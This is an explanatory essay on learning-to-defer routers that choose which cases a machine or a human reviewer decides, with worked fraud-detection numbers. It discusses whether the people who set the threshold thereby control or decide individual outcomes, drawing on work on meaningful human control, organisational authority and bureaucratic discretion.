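# Who decides when a learned rule chooses which cases people see

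## How a deferral router works and what human control over it could mean

In a deferral system, a machine decides most cases and a person decides the rest. Large online platforms moderate content in roughly this way, with an algorithm filtering out material that is easy to recognise and human moderators screening what remains. Fraud analysts work with models that clear most purchases without them, and researchers have proposed the same division of labour for reading chest X-rays. Every such system has a router, a rule usually learned from data that sends each case to the machine or to a person. Sending a case to a person is called deferral.

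The router matters for human control of automated decisions because it determines which cases a person ever sees. A company can truthfully say that people decide its difficult cases even if a single number determines which cases count as difficult. The router owner, meaning the person or body with the power to set or change the router, may never look at a case. People disagree about whether the owner still controls how individual cases turn out. One view is that setting the router is the decision that counts. A second is that good enough control over the rule is control over the cases. A third is that control requires a person's judgment on the particular case. Much of the disagreement depends on what a router contains.

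### One purchase, three parts

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, use online fraud detection as their running example. A merchant receives thousands of purchases a day, and human analysts have time to review only a small fraction, perhaps 5%. The system consists of a predictor, a router and a human reviewer who receives deferred cases.

In an invented example, the predictor, a model trained on past purchases, gives a purchase a 0.12 probability of fraud. Its answer is "legitimate", and its confidence score, the machine's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, is 0.88. The router compares this score with a threshold, the lowest score at which the machine decides a case instead of a person. If the threshold is 0.95, the router sends the purchase to an analyst, who may have information the model lacks and who approves or declines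 it. Had the model put the probability of fraud at 0.03, its confidence would have been 0.97, and the purchase would have gone through without anyone seeing it.

### Where the threshold comes from

The oldest answer treats the threshold as a matter of prices. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and that a human look costs $c$, whatever the case. If the machine's confidence is $p$, letting it decide costs $1-p$ on average, since that is how often it will be wrong. Sending the case to a person costs $c$. Deferral is cheaper when

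$$1-p > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1-c.$$

If a human review counts as one twentieth as bad as an error ($c = 0.05$), the threshold is 0.95. If it counts as one fifth as bad ($c = 0.20$), the threshold drops to 0.80 and the machine decides our purchase itself. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) calls this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970.

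The derivation assumes that all errors are equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose a missed fraud costs 10, a wrongly declined purchase 1, and a human review 0.2, and write $\beta$ for the probability of fraud. Approving costs $10\beta$ on average and declining costs $1-\beta$, so review has the lowest average cost when $\beta$ is between 0.02 and 0.80. There are now two thresholds, with the deferred cases between them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) also uses this form. The purchase with a 0.03 probability of fraud, which was previously approved without review, now goes to an analyst because somebody has decided that missing a fraud is worse than annoying a customer, even though the model has not changed.

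Chow's rule also assumes that the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An owner who sets the threshold at 0.95 accepts a 5% risk of error on the least certain purchase that the machine keeps. If purchases scored at 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the owner is accepting three times that risk and cannot tell from the threshold.

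How many cases people see depends on the threshold together with the spread of the scores. Coverage is the share of all cases that the machine decides itself. If $F(t)$ is the fraction of cases that score below the threshold $t$, then

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - F(t).$$

Suppose 700 of a day's 10,000 purchases score below 0.95. The analysts receive those 700, and coverage is 93%. On a day with more unusual purchases, more of them score low, so the same threshold produces a longer queue.

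Many organisations have to work in the other direction, from a fixed number of analysts to a threshold. If the team can look at 500 purchases a day, the router owner ranks the day's purchases by confidence, lowest first, and counts up to the five-hundredth. If that purchase scores just under 0.93, the threshold is 0.93. Nobody has weighed how bad an error is against how bad a look is, but under Chow's rule the staffing level now implies that a look is 0.07 times as bad as an error. This equivalence between a limit and a penalty is standard in optimisation, and Narasimhan and colleagues rely on it when they note that their method, which is built around a penalty for each deferral, can also handle a hard limit. A staffing decision is therefore also a decision about how much machine error to tolerate, though the people who make it may not see it that way.

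### Learning to defer

Chow's rule combines the reviewer's salary, delays and mistakes into one constant, as if the reviewer were equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues give a medical example of why this goes wrong. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind, so a confidence rule sends those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, it would be better for the model to answer despite its low confidence, and to send the doctor cases where a doctor helps.

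Their remedy is learning to defer: training a router on data about both the machine's and the human's performance. The quantity to minimise is the loss of the whole system. Written with losses as positive numbers, it is

$$L = \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat y^{\,\text{machine}}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i,\hat y^{\,\text{human}}_i) + s_i\,\gamma\big].$$

For each training case $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if the router defers and 0 if it does not, $y_i$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how bad an answer is, and $\gamma$ is an optional fixed penalty for consulting a person. Each case adds the machine's loss to the total if the machine decides, or the person's loss plus $\gamma$ if the person decides. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, it combines with $\gamma$ into a single constant and the method reduces to the older approach. Chow's setting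 is therefore a special case of theirs.

For the purchase with confidence 0.88, the machine's expected error is 0.12. If analysts are right about only 80% of such purchases, their expected error is 0.20, so the purchase should stay with the machine even if a review would take no analyst time. The evidence that real systems gain from this comparison is weaker than the argument for it. Madras and colleagues could not easily obtain records of real decisions, so they simulated three reviewers (one accurate, one heavily biased, one inconsistent) and found that learning to defer improved accuracy or fairness with each.

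Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out what the best possible router does when every error costs the same and looks are free. It defers exactly when the machine's probability of being right is no higher than the reviewer's:

$$\text{defer if}\quad \max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \le P(M=Y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is what the machine knows about the case, $Y$ the correct answer and $M$ the reviewer's answer. To train towards this rule they treat "defer" as one more possible answer beside the ordinary labels. The model spreads a probability $q$ over all of them, and the training loss on a case with correct answer $y$ is

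$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[M=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct label. The second raises the probability of deferral, but only on training cases the reviewer got right. The developer can use an added weight to encourage or discourage deferral.

Because one loss trains both the router and the predictor, the predictor adapts to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, the larger of which the reviewer classifies perfectly, and a predictor that can only draw straight lines. Trained alone, the predictor is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither. Trained together with the router, it fits only the smaller group, and does so well. Leitão and colleagues point out that this specialisation makes the predictor useless on the purchases it was expected to pass on, so it can neither advise the analysts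 about them nor stand in if the analysts are suddenly unavailable.

Later work has also shown that the 2020 loss is harder to use than its theory suggests. Mozannar and Sontag proved that it leads to the best rule with unlimited data and unrestricted models. Narasimhan and colleagues found that when the loss includes a fixed penalty for sending a case to a human, it treats every wrong label as slightly right, and the predictor becomes less accurate even on its own training data. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues built a simple artificial problem that a predictor and router can solve together without error, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. They proposed a new loss that does find one in such settings. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), several extensions of the 2020 loss to more than one reviewer inherited the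 weakness. The formula for the best router is therefore settled, but any router in use only approximates it, and how closely depends on how people trained it.

### Deferral on a budget

None of this limits how often the system defers. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, add a cap so that people decide at most a share $b$ of the cases. They prove that, for any given predictor, the best router defers a case when the machine's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold that the cap determines. In effect, the router ranks cases by how much a person would help and defers them in that order until it reaches the cap.

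Five invented purchases show how this differs from ranking by confidence.

| Purchase | Machine's chance of error | Analyst's chance of error | Analyst's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If the analysts have time for two of the five purchases, a confidence rule sends them A and B, because the machine is least sure of those. The budget rule sends them B and C. It leaves A, the hardest of the five, with the machine because A is nearly as hard for a person. It would leave D with the machine even if the analysts had time for everything. The budget rule gives people the cases where they make the most difference, so it is wrong to describe such a system as one in which people take the difficult cases.

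Nobody knows the values in the last three columns when a new purchase arrives, because they depend on the correct answer and the analyst's opinion, which both come later. Okati and colleagues therefore train another model to imitate the ideal rule. Their cap on deferrals is also an average over the whole stream of cases, so an unusual afternoon can still bring more deferrals than the analysts can handle.

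Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, treat the cap as one of a family of constraints. An owner can also limit how much the rate of positive decisions differs between demographic groups, or require deferral on inputs unlike the training data. The method first estimates a set of probabilities for each case, then tunes the decision rule until it meets the chosen limits. Two of the results look odd to the person whose case it is. A limit on group differences generally leads to different thresholds for different groups. The method also allows randomness, because the best fixed rule under a cap can be computationally intractable to find, so chance may determine whether a human reviews a case that falls exactly at a threshold.

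### Separating the score from the threshold

Suppose the merchant hires more analysts and wants to change the cost assigned to each review. If that cost is part of the training loss, the merchant may have to train a new router, and may also have to retrain the predictor if the two are trained together. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes these single-stage methods from two-stage methods, which learn only the router and leave an existing predictor unchanged. Two-stage methods are appealing because large pretrained models are now so expensive to retrain.

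*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent deferral router for a fixed predictor. The method defines an "ideal distribution" for the predictor by reweighting the stream of cases so that those the predictor handles well count for more, with a penalty for straying too far from the real stream. It defines a second ideal distribution for the expert. The router's score for a case is the ratio of its weight in the first distribution to its weight in the second. A low ratio means that the case suits the expert better than the predictor, and the router defers when the ratio is at or below a threshold.

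In the trained variant, a case's weight is the average of $\exp(-\text{loss}/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ (here a "temperature", not the fixed charge above) controls how sharply errors reduce the weight. If a right answer has loss 0, a wrong one has loss 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, then a right answer contributes 1 and a wrong one about 0.135. For purchase B, the machine's weight is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.135, or about 0.74, and the analyst's is about 0.91, so their ratio is 0.81. The constants that turn weights into proper distributions only rescale the threshold. The ratio is 0.86 for C, 0.97 for A, 0.99 for E and 1.08 for D. With these numbers, the order is the same as in the budget rule.

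The error rates are unknown in practice, and consulting the expert before deciding whether to defer a case would defeat the purpose. So Soen and colleagues train a small network to tell the two reweighted sets of cases apart and use its output as the score. The operator runs the network on validation cases and picks the threshold that defers the desired percentage. To change that percentage later, for example from 5% to 10%, the operator can pick another threshold without retraining anything.

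The separation predates the 2026 method. In 2022, Narasimhan and colleagues showed how to learn the machine's and the expert's error estimates once and vary the deferral cost afterwards. The 2026 method adds a different score, which held up well when Soen and colleagues corrupted the training data with wrong labels or made the expert a narrow specialist. On clean data the methods performed about equally, and a simpler method beat the 2026 one in some of the corrupted settings. The theoretical guarantees hold for one deferral cost at a time, so they don't cover moving the threshold freely, although accuracy held up when Soen and colleagues tried it. Changing the temperature, unlike moving the threshold, requires retraining. The "experts" in the experiments were neural networks, usually larger than the predictor, so the experiments did not test how well the method ranks cases for tired or inconsistent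 human reviewers.

The convenience of setting the threshold separately from the score matters more for control than the accuracy figures do. It lets a manager who understands nothing about the model change which purchases people see by editing one number.

### What a router owner chooses

A router that looks like one number contains at least seven choices.

- The target label, meaning what counts as the right answer in training. In the X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, the label may come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the reviewer is a single radiologist outside that panel. The router then learns to trust the reviewer to the extent that the reviewer agrees with the panel.
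- The costs of errors. Counting all errors alike is a choice too, and one that much of the literature makes for convenience.
- The cost of a human look. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a common form, in which deferral costs a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge. Somebody has to supply both numbers.
- The training data, including whose past decisions stand for "the human". Standard methods need a human answer for every training case, which Leitão and colleagues consider unrealistic where analysts have only ever seen the purchases that an earlier router sent them.
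- The threshold.
- Review capacity, which is to say how many reviewers there are and how long each may spend on a case.
- The default when no reviewer is free. The purchase can wait, or the machine's answer can stand, or the system can decline everything it could not get checked. The formulas above all assume that a deferred case reaches somebody, so they leave this choice to whoever builds the queue.

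These choices constrain one another. Once the scores exist, error costs and the cost of a review determine one threshold, and review capacity determines another. The two will usually differ, so an organisation that has set both has to choose which one to follow. Different people also tend to make these choices. A data scientist picks the label, a finance department sets the headcount, and an engineer writes the default at some point before launch, so "the router owner" may be several people who have never met to discuss it.

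### Meaningful human control

The demand that people have more than nominal control over autonomous systems came out of a campaign about weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called in March 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over "individual attacks". In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control is meaningful only if it is more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

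Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva, derive the minimal meaning of "meaningful human control" from two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The phrase spread quickly, partly because it left so much open. Article 36 (2016) describes it as an approach for structuring debate, and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says the drawback of its popularity is that nobody knows what it means in practice.

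Much less is at stake in the merchant's case, but the same premises can be applied to it. The second premise applies to the analyst, who is just pressing the button if she approves purchases because the screen shows 0.88. The first applies to the machine, but it rules out very little, since a router whose owner chose and tested the threshold does not obviously operate without any human control. Neither premise settles whether a purchase that scored 0.97 and went through without anyone seeing it was under human control.

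Human control over that purchase could take two forms. Rule-level control means setting, testing and revising the router, while case-level control means that a person judges the particular case before the outcome takes effect. Roff and Moyes include something of both. They call for predictable and reliable technology, which people can secure in advance, and for timely human action with the potential to intervene, which needs somebody present at the time. They also want mechanisms that operate before, during and after use. The insistence on individual attacks suggests case-level control but does not strictly require it, because a commander might claim to control each attack by having fixed tightly enough the conditions under which any attack can happen. A router owner can make the same claim about purchases. At the 5% review rate in Leitão and colleagues' example, case-level control reaches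 at most one purchase in twenty, and the other nineteen are under human control only if the owner's claim is right.

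## The view that whoever sets the router decides the cases

On the first of the three views, whoever sets the router has already decided the cases, including those that a reviewer looks at later. A router owner who claims to control only the nineteen purchases that nobody reviews may therefore be claiming too little. The view is tempting whenever a company answers a complaint by blaming its computer, since somebody chose what the computer would do.

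The argument for it has six steps.

1. Every case ends with either the machine's answer or the reviewer's answer, and the router determines which of the two takes effect.
2. On some cases the two answers differ.
3. On those cases, therefore, the router determines the outcome.
4. What the router does follows from its design, threshold and training data, and the router owner chose all of these and could have chosen otherwise.
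5. Whoever makes a choice that determines an outcome, and could have chosen otherwise, decides that outcome.
6. So the router owner decides every case on which the machine and the reviewer differ.

This conclusion is narrower than the view it supports, because it leaves out the cases on which the machine and the reviewer agree. Step 4 is also less certain than it looks, since "the router owner" may be several people. But the argument relies mostly on step 5, whose truth depends on what "decides" means.

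### Four meanings of "decides"

When people say that someone decided an outcome, they may mean that she caused it, so that it would have been different if she had chosen differently. They may mean that she exercised discretion, using her own judgment to choose among several options the rules left open. They may mean that she had the right to decide, because her organisation or the law treats her choice as binding. Or they may mean that she is responsible for the outcome, so that she has to answer for it and others can fairly blame her or ask her to put it right.

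A judge who sentences someone usually causes the outcome, exercises discretion, holds the right to decide and bears the responsibility. In an organisation, one person can easily do some of these without the others. An engineer who types in a threshold that her manager dictated causes thousands of outcomes but exercises no discretion. If the manager signed the change without reading it, he held the right to decide and will probably bear the responsibility, but he didn't use much judgment of his own.

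If "decides" means "causes", step 5 is true almost by definition, and the remaining question is how many outcomes the owner causes. The other meanings require more than a causal link, and the arguments for them come from research on organisations and political power.

### Counting outcomes in 10,000 cases

A hypothetical batch contains 10,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, such as approval and refusal. The machine does better than the reviewers on cases where its confidence is high and much worse on cases where its confidence is low.

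| Confidence score | Cases | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 6,000 | 120 (2%) | 300 (5%) |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 240 (8%) |
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) |

With the threshold at 0.95, the machine decides the top band and people decide the other two. That gives 120 + 240 + 120 = 480 errors and takes 4,000 reviews. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.80, the machine takes over the middle band as well. There are now 120 + 300 + 120 = 540 errors, and people carry out only 1,000 reviews. (For comparison, the machine alone would make 720 errors and people alone 660.) The owner has accepted 60 more errors in return for 3,000 fewer reviews:

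$$\frac{4{,}000-1{,}000}{540-480}=\frac{3{,}000}{60}=50.$$

In the middle band, a reviewer makes only two fewer errors per hundred cases than the machine, so it takes 50 reviews to avoid one error. Someone who makes this change knowingly is therefore treating 50 reviews as worth at least one error. If a review costs £4, she would rather let an error happen than spend £200 to prevent it. Chow's rule would count a review as a fifth of an error at this threshold, but that figure includes the reviewer's own mistakes.

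The owner's choice is understandable. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) conclude from an economic model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. The middle band is an example. The choice's effect on individual people is harder to see, because the net figure of 60 errors hides most of it.

Suppose that the machine and the reviewers make their errors independently. The 3,000 cases in the middle band then divide as follows.

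- Both are right in 0.90 × 0.92 × 3,000 = 2,484 cases.
- The machine is wrong and the reviewer right in 0.10 × 0.92 × 3,000 = 276.
- The machine is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.90 × 0.08 × 3,000 = 216.
- Both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.08 × 3,000 = 24, and because there are only two possible outcomes, they give the same wrong answer.

Lowering the threshold therefore changes the outcome for 492 people. It makes 276 right outcomes wrong and 216 wrong outcomes right, which accounts for the 60 extra errors.

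The same calculation applies to the remaining reviewers. In the lowest band, they correct the machine in 0.30 × 0.88 × 1,000 = 264 cases and override a correct answer in 0.70 × 0.12 × 1,000 = 84, so their review changes 348 of the machine's outcomes. By this measure, whoever lowered the threshold changed more outcomes with that one edit than the reviewers did by judging 1,000 cases.

The owner's total is higher partly because the middle band is three times as large as the lowest. Lowering the threshold changes 16% of outcomes in the middle band, while review changes 35% in the lowest. The two totals also don't measure separate contributions, since the reviewers could not have changed any of their 348 outcomes if the router had kept those cases with the machine. Still, if causing an outcome is enough to count as deciding it, the owner decides a great many outcomes.

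### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

Economists have a standard way to separate the right to decide from control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Their model has a principal, such as a board of directors, and a subordinate who looks for projects and recommends one. With probability $E$ the principal learns enough to pick the project she likes best, which earns her $B$. If she learns nothing but the subordinate has learned which project is which, as he does with probability $e$, he recommends his own favourite. It earns her only a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ on average. She accepts it anyway, because a blind choice would probably be worse. Before she pays the cost of finding things out, she can expect

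$$E\,B+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

Suppose $E$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 0.8. The principal can always overrule the subordinate, but her own choice prevails only 10% of the time. His prevails 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, and in the remaining 18% neither knows enough to act. The subordinate therefore has most of the real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority throughout. A principal with too many matters to look into has even less real authority.

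This counts against the view that the router owner decides individual cases. The owner may have the right to overrule any of the 10,000 outcomes but knows almost nothing about any of them, so $E$ is close to zero. The reviewer knows the facts of a deferred case and therefore has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over it. When the machine keeps a case, nobody in the organisation has looked at the facts, so no person has real authority over it.

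The theory supports the view better if the decision in question is how to set the router. A manager who approves whatever threshold a data scientist recommends has formal authority over the threshold, but the data scientist has real authority. Aghion and Tirole also show that, leaving aside its effects on effort, formal authority over a decision matters only when both parties know what the options would lead to. If the manager cannot tell what a threshold of 0.80 would do, the data scientist's recommendation takes effect no matter which of them has the right to choose. So "whoever sets the router" cannot simply mean the person with formal authority over it.

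Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an organisation that can give the final say to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the principal's best option with probability $E$ and needs no motivation. The person has to work to learn about the options, and how hard she works depends on who has the final say. She chooses her effort $e$ so that

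$$(1-\beta E)\,b=g'(e)\ \text{ if she decides,}\qquad (1-E)\,b=g'(e)\ \text{ if the AI decides.}$$

Here $b$ is what she gains from her favourite option, $\beta$ is the fraction of $b$ she gets when the AI's choice goes ahead, and $g'(e)$ is the burden on her of a little more effort. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, she never works harder under the AI's authority than under her own, and usually works less.

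Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ and $B$ are 1, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $E$ is 0.6, and the marginal cost of effort equals $e$. The person learns about the options with probability 0.7 if she has the final say and 0.4 if the AI has it. The principal can expect 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 under human authority and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.728 under the AI's. Without any AI the person would work hardest, and the principal could expect 0.80, which is more than with this AI under either arrangement. Athey and colleagues conclude more generally that an organisation may want a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its people working.

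In a footnote, Athey and colleagues add that decision rights can depend on quantities that everyone observes. A router that compares a confidence score with a threshold allocates them this way. Their model concerns a single decision rather than a stream of cases, and they have no data on how real reviewers respond, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much a given threshold reduces reviewers' effort. It does give a reason to expect that an owner who moves the threshold affects more than the cases that are reassigned. It does not support the claim that the owner decides the cases, because the principal in the model allocates authority and the person or AI that receives it makes the final decision.

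### Keeping cases off the agenda

Political scientists have long argued about whether someone can hold power over a decision without taking part in it. In the mid-twentieth century, sociologists studying American communities kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) blamed the disagreement on the two groups' assumptions and methods. They argued that power has two faces and that the political scientists saw only the first, which is getting one's way when people openly contest an issue. The second is confining open decisions to safe issues, so that troublesome ones never come up.

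A router has a similar effect on a queue of cases. After the owner lowers the threshold to 0.80, the middle band contains 300 machine errors that no reviewer can object to, because no reviewer sees them. Reviewers then have no say over nine cases in ten, though someone who studied only their decisions would find them free to approve or refuse as they thought right.

The comparison with politics understates the owner's influence in one respect. Usually nothing changes when a city council keeps an issue off its agenda, but when a router keeps a case from the reviewers, the machine decides it instead. The owner therefore chooses both which cases people don't see and what happens to those cases.

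Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a "nondecision" does not distinguish covert control from a bias in the system that no one in particular brought about. The same distinction applies to routers. A manager who lowers the threshold so that reviewers will stop finding embarrassing errors is exercising covert control. If reviewers never see a certain kind of case because the training data happened to contain few of them, the effect on the queue may be the same, although nobody intended it. An identifiable person holds agenda power in the first situation, but in the second it is hard to say that anyone decided anything, even though the cases turned out differently as a result.

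### Discretion moves to the designers

The best-known evidence that discretion can move from the people who handle cases to the people who build systems comes from Dutch public administration. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants and had wide latitude. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

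Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step required officials to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

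Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case. Under the new system, cameras record the offence, a computer issues a fixed fine, and a prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals. A prosecutor might once have lowered the fine for a driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law does not allow this.

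Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the system designers, legal staff and computer experts have become the equivalent of the officials they replaced. These people choose definitions, settle what vague terms mean and determine how one process connects to another. In the student grant system, they had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and they exercised discretion in doing so because they could have read the rules differently. An administrative court later rejected their reading, so they did not have the final say on what the law required.

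This evidence gives the view only limited support. Bovens and Zouridis restrict their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under detailed legislation, and leave open whether anything similar happens in teaching, nursing or policing. They also describe the discretion that has moved to the designers as discretion over drafting the rules, not over applying them to individual cases, which is why they treat it as a problem of political control. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that the designers exercise discretion over the rule, but they do not claim that the designers decide each case.

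A designer who defines "income" for a benefits system has more influence over outcomes than someone who can only move a threshold. The definition affects what each applicant receives, whereas the threshold determines who or what handles the case. An owner who also chooses the target label and how much weight each kind of error gets comes closer to Bovens and Zouridis's designers.

In their later work, *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens deal with routing directly. They report that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decides some 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Civil servants handled a child benefit claim if the system had marked it as a possible fraud or if it had an international element with missing data. Fraud-risk rules selected tax returns for manual checking. People had written the routing rules in both systems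 in advance, with no learning involved, but the remaining staff still see only the cases the system passes to them. Zouridis and colleagues count this as a loss of discretion even where a person still makes the decision.

Some findings point the other way. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) studied two Dutch cases and found that room for interpretation survived at the operational level but was concealed by the computer system. Other researchers found that inspectors acted strategically to protect their discretion. If discretion is often hidden rather than transferred, an owner who judges by a system's design will overestimate how far it decides the cases.

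### Where the machine and the reviewer agree

An opponent of the view can accept all the arithmetic and point to the cases it leaves out. The outcome of a case is

$$\text{outcome}=\begin{cases}\text{reviewer's answer} & \text{if the router defers,}\\ \text{machine's answer} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and when the two answers are the same, it makes no difference which line applies. The two thresholds treat 7,000 of the 10,000 cases identically. Among the 3,000 that change hands, machine and reviewer agree on 2,508. Lowering the threshold changes fewer than 5% of all outcomes. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, rely on the same point in studying a related problem, when to show a human decision-maker extra information. Their best policy is also a threshold, set partly by a budget, and they note that errors in estimating the benefit have no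 effect on how two policies compare where both would show the information or both withhold it.

The count of 492 also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Let $q$ be the share of middle-band cases that the machine and the reviewer both get wrong. The number of outcomes that change is then

$$3{,}000\times(0.10+0.08-2q).$$

If the reviewers and the machine never err on the same case, $q$ is 0 and 540 outcomes change. If the machine also gets wrong every case the reviewers get wrong, $q$ is 0.08 and only 60 change. The net increase in errors is 60 either way. Some overlap is likely, since the same misleading case can cause both to err, so the true number is probably below 492. Overlap also reduces the reviewers' influence, but less severely. With maximum overlap, human review in the lowest band still changes 180 outcomes, three times the 60 that the owner changes in the middle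 band. Whether the owner's edit matters more than the reviewers' work therefore depends on how often the reviewers and the machine err on the same cases, which the table does not show.

All this reduces the number of outcomes that the owner causes, but not to zero. The objection also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend the reviewer's importance. When errors are independent, the reviewer agrees with the machine on 652 of the 1,000 cases in the lowest band. By the same reasoning, she decided none of those, although she may have examined each one carefully. Most people would say that she did decide them, because she had discretion over them and not because she changed the outcome. That reason does not apply to the owner, who never considered those cases.

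The objection also understates the owner's influence in one respect. It assumes that reviewers' answers stay the same whatever the router does, which there is reason to doubt. Suppose lowering the threshold to 0.80 gives reviewers more time for each case, and their error rate in the lowest band falls from 12% to 9%. Total errors would be 510 rather than 540, and the owner would avoid 100 reviews for each extra error instead of 50. Outcomes would have changed even on cases that went to a reviewer under both thresholds. In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues found signs that people follow a machine's prediction less when a system supplies it automatically than when they ask for it. Their evidence is indirect and concerns advice, not deferral, but it suggests that the arrangement can affect how people judge.

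*A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes shared causation more cleanly. In its model, the machine receives some information $x$ and makes a recommendation $f(x)$. The human sees that recommendation and private information $z$, such as a conversation with the patient, and then chooses the action $g(f(x),z)$, where $f$ is the machine's rule and $g$ the human's. Neither rule alone determines the action, and which $f$ is best depends on the $g$ it works with. Similarly, in deferral, how many outcomes an owner changes by moving a threshold depends on the reviewers who receive the deferred cases. The owner is one of several causes of the result, which is enough for responsibility but does not single the owner out as the one who decides.

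### A distribution without names

Even where machine and reviewer disagree, the owner does not know whose case it is. When she lowers the threshold, she can predict that about 276 people will get a wrong outcome instead of a right one, but she cannot name any of them and has no view about what any of them should get. She has picked a distribution of outcomes, which in ordinary speech is different from deciding someone's case. A health authority that closes an emergency department at night can expect some patients to die on the longer journey and has to answer for those deaths, but few people would say it decided that a particular patient should die.

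However, the distribution is less anonymous to the people affected than to the owner. A person chosen at random from the middle band has a 16% chance that review would have changed her outcome. If she is one of the 300 people about whom the machine is wrong, a reviewer would have had a 92% chance of correcting the error, and it will matter little to her that the owner did not know who she was.

The objection is also stronger for deferred cases than for automated ones. A trained predictor usually gives the same answer for the same data, so when the owner leaves a case with the machine, its outcome is then fixed, and she could check what it is. When the router sends the case to a person, the outcome remains open. Lowering the threshold in our batch therefore settles 3,000 outcomes, at least for anyone who has the data, and raising it again would reopen them. A Dutch speeding fine is an extreme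 example of a settled outcome, because the camera measures the speed and the law sets the same penalty for a given excess over the limit, which leaves nothing to judgment.

Owners also vary in how much they know. Someone who picks a threshold on last year's validation data, before any of this year's cases exist, is choosing among distributions. But an owner who ranks the day's purchases by confidence and draws a line after the five-hundredth can see whose purchase is on each side. She might notice a friend's purchase just on the wrong side and move the line by one place. If the purchase then goes to an analyst, she has not yet chosen its outcome, but if it stays with a machine whose answer she can read, she has decided her friend's case in every sense. This differs from a legitimate adjustment in what she knew and what she was trying to do, not in the threshold itself.

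### The router or the people who can change it

Many routers stay in use after the people who set them leave. Suppose the data scientist who chose 0.80 left two years ago and her successor has never changed the number. The threshold still determines which cases people see. Her departure would have changed nothing if the authority over the cases lay in the router, but a rule cannot hold rights, weigh options or answer for anything. The other three kinds of deciding therefore have to belong to people, whatever the router causes.

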